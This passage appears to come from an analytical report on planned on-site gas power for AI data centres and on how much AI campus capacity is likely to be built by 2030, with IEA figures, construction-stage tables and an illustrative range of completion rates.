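The most quoted figure for these plans is about 180 GW. Skai gives this as the total capacity of planned gas power stations in a passage about the United States, and says it is close to that of all the gas plants in the European Union. It does not specify whether the figure covers only plants for data centres or all new gas plants, including those that utilities are building for general supply.

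The 180 GW appears to cover plants for data centres, judging by the April figures. Spencer and Singh then counted more than 100 GW of planned on-site gas capacity worldwide, of which only about 13 GW was outside the United States. The American share, close to 90 GW, was more than a third of all gas capacity planned in the country, so the national total was at most about 260 GW. If the 180 GW covered all gas plants planned in the United States, planned capacity would have fallen by almost a third in seven months, during a rush to order turbines. It seems more likely that planned capacity for data centres doubled. However, the figure may include some plants outside the United States, or some that are dedicated to data centres but not on the same site.

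Companies are unlikely to build most of the 180 GW of on-site gas capacity. On-site plants need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines for each gigawatt of demand. At that ratio, 180 GW could supply roughly 105 to 140 GW of data centres, about as much as the 120 GW of new data-centre capacity the IEA expects worldwide by 2030. In April, the agency projected only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas by 2030, enough for 9 to 20 GW of demand.

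Satellite images also show that many of the plants are at an early stage. The IEA could track 50 GW of on-site gas plants, and the table shows what stage they had reached in two successive years.

| Stage | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-construction | Nearly 90% | 75% |
| Site preparation started | 1% | 10% |
| Buildings visible | 6% | 11% |
| Completed or nearly so | 5% | 5% |

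About a fifth of the capacity was under construction by February 2026, up from 7% a year earlier, but the completed share had not grown. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, a press release on the April report, attributes the slow start to technical and financial hurdles. One hurdle is that an AI campus's load can change faster than a turbine can adjust its output, so the plant also needs batteries.

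The cost of on-site power is a smaller obstacle than it first appears, because leaving a data centre idle costs more. On-site power costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if the turbines are available 85% of the time, while large industrial users in the cheapest American states pay about $60 for grid power. At a load factor of 70%, the difference is $740 to $980 a year per kilowatt of capacity. The data centre itself costs at least $4,000 a year per kilowatt.

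The argument holds only if the turbines arrive before the grid connection. With a five-year wait for new orders, they often won't, and the IEA doubts that on-site generation is a faster way to power data centres at scale. A developer who reserved turbines in 2024 has an advantage over one who orders them now. Even if the 93 campuses took half of the on-site gas supply projected for 2030, that would cover only about 5 to 10 GW of their remaining 33 GW. Most of the rest would have to come from the grid.

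### Reasons to expect most of it, and reasons to expect less

Recent construction is the best reason to expect most of the 50 GW to be built. If the campuses had about 7 GW at the end of 2025, they have added roughly 10 GW this year. At that pace they would reach 50 GW in early 2030. Developers have also secured land and built roads and substations at these sites, and adding a hall to a working campus is easier than starting a new one.

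The money is available for now. Completing the remaining 33 GW would cost $1.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion at the IEA's price per kilowatt. The leading cloud companies and neo-clouds announced $715 billion of capital spending for 2026, 75% more than the year before. Two years of spending at this level would roughly cover the cost, although some of the money goes to other things, such as ordinary cloud servers and offices. Demand has also kept up so far. The IEA reports that the main providers of AI models tripled their active users and increased their revenue fivefold in a year.

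The spending is less certain to last. Spencer and Singh expected it to absorb almost all the cash that the largest companies generate in 2026, and those companies are borrowing more to keep spending. AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Investors had become more cautious by early 2026. The market value of the big cloud companies had stopped rising, and the neo-clouds had lost nearly all their gains since March 2025. A neo-cloud that cannot borrow cheaply may have to stop building, even if its customers still want the computers.

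A half-built data hall is also less of a financial commitment than it looks from above. About 80% of data centre investment goes on things other than energy equipment, mostly computers, which companies buy late in the project. An owner who loses confidence can leave the finished shell empty or stop after the current phase, and lose only a fraction of the full cost. Cancelling an announced phase before construction starts costs even less.

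Local opposition is another risk. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, equivalent to 2 to 2.5 GW of AI data centres at the IEA's price per gigawatt. Opposition mostly threatens new sites, although neighbours can also fight the expansion of an existing campus or the gas turbines it depends on.

In April, Spencer and Singh left the IEA's central projection for 2030 almost unchanged despite booming investment, because they judged that shortages would hold back growth in the near term. They also thought demand could exceed expectations after 2030, once new factories and power lines had eased those shortages. On this view, much of the missing capacity is more likely to be delayed than cancelled.

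### An illustrative range for 2030

Applying a completion rate to each stage gives a rough estimate of the capacity the campuses could have by the end of 2030. AI campuses are too new to have a track record, so the rates below are assumptions and the result is an illustration rather than a forecast.

| Stage in November 2026 | Capacity | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 17 GW | 100% | 100% | 100% |
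| Under construction | 17 GW | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Planned only | 16 GW | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| **Total by the end of 2030** | **50 GW** | **35 GW** | **40 GW** | **46 GW** |

In the middle case, for example, the total is

17 + (17 × 0.9) + (16 × 0.5) = 40.3 GW.

The rates for halls under construction are high because four years is ample time to finish one, even with a long wait for a transformer. The rate for planned phases is the weakest assumption. As a loose comparison, about a sixth of the on-site gas plant capacity in pre-construction moved to a later stage within a year, and at that pace about half would do so in four years. Some of that half would still be unfinished by then, which argues for a rate below 50%. But a new phase of a working campus should have better prospects than a new power station.

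The split between stages affects the total less than the completion rates do. If only 10 GW is under construction and 23 GW is planned, the range becomes 31 to 45 GW. Raising the completion rate for planned phases from 25% to 80% adds almost 9 GW to the total under the original split and almost 13 GW under this one.

None of the three cases requires developers to build faster than they have this year. The high case needs about 7 GW a year until the end of 2030, and the middle case less than 6 GW. The low case, at a little over 4 GW a year, would mean a sharp slowdown, for example because developers lose funding in 2027 or grid delays stop most of the later phases. Reaching the full 50 GW by the end of 2030 would take about 8 GW a year, still less than the estimate for 2026, but developers would also have to finish all 93 campuses in full and on time.
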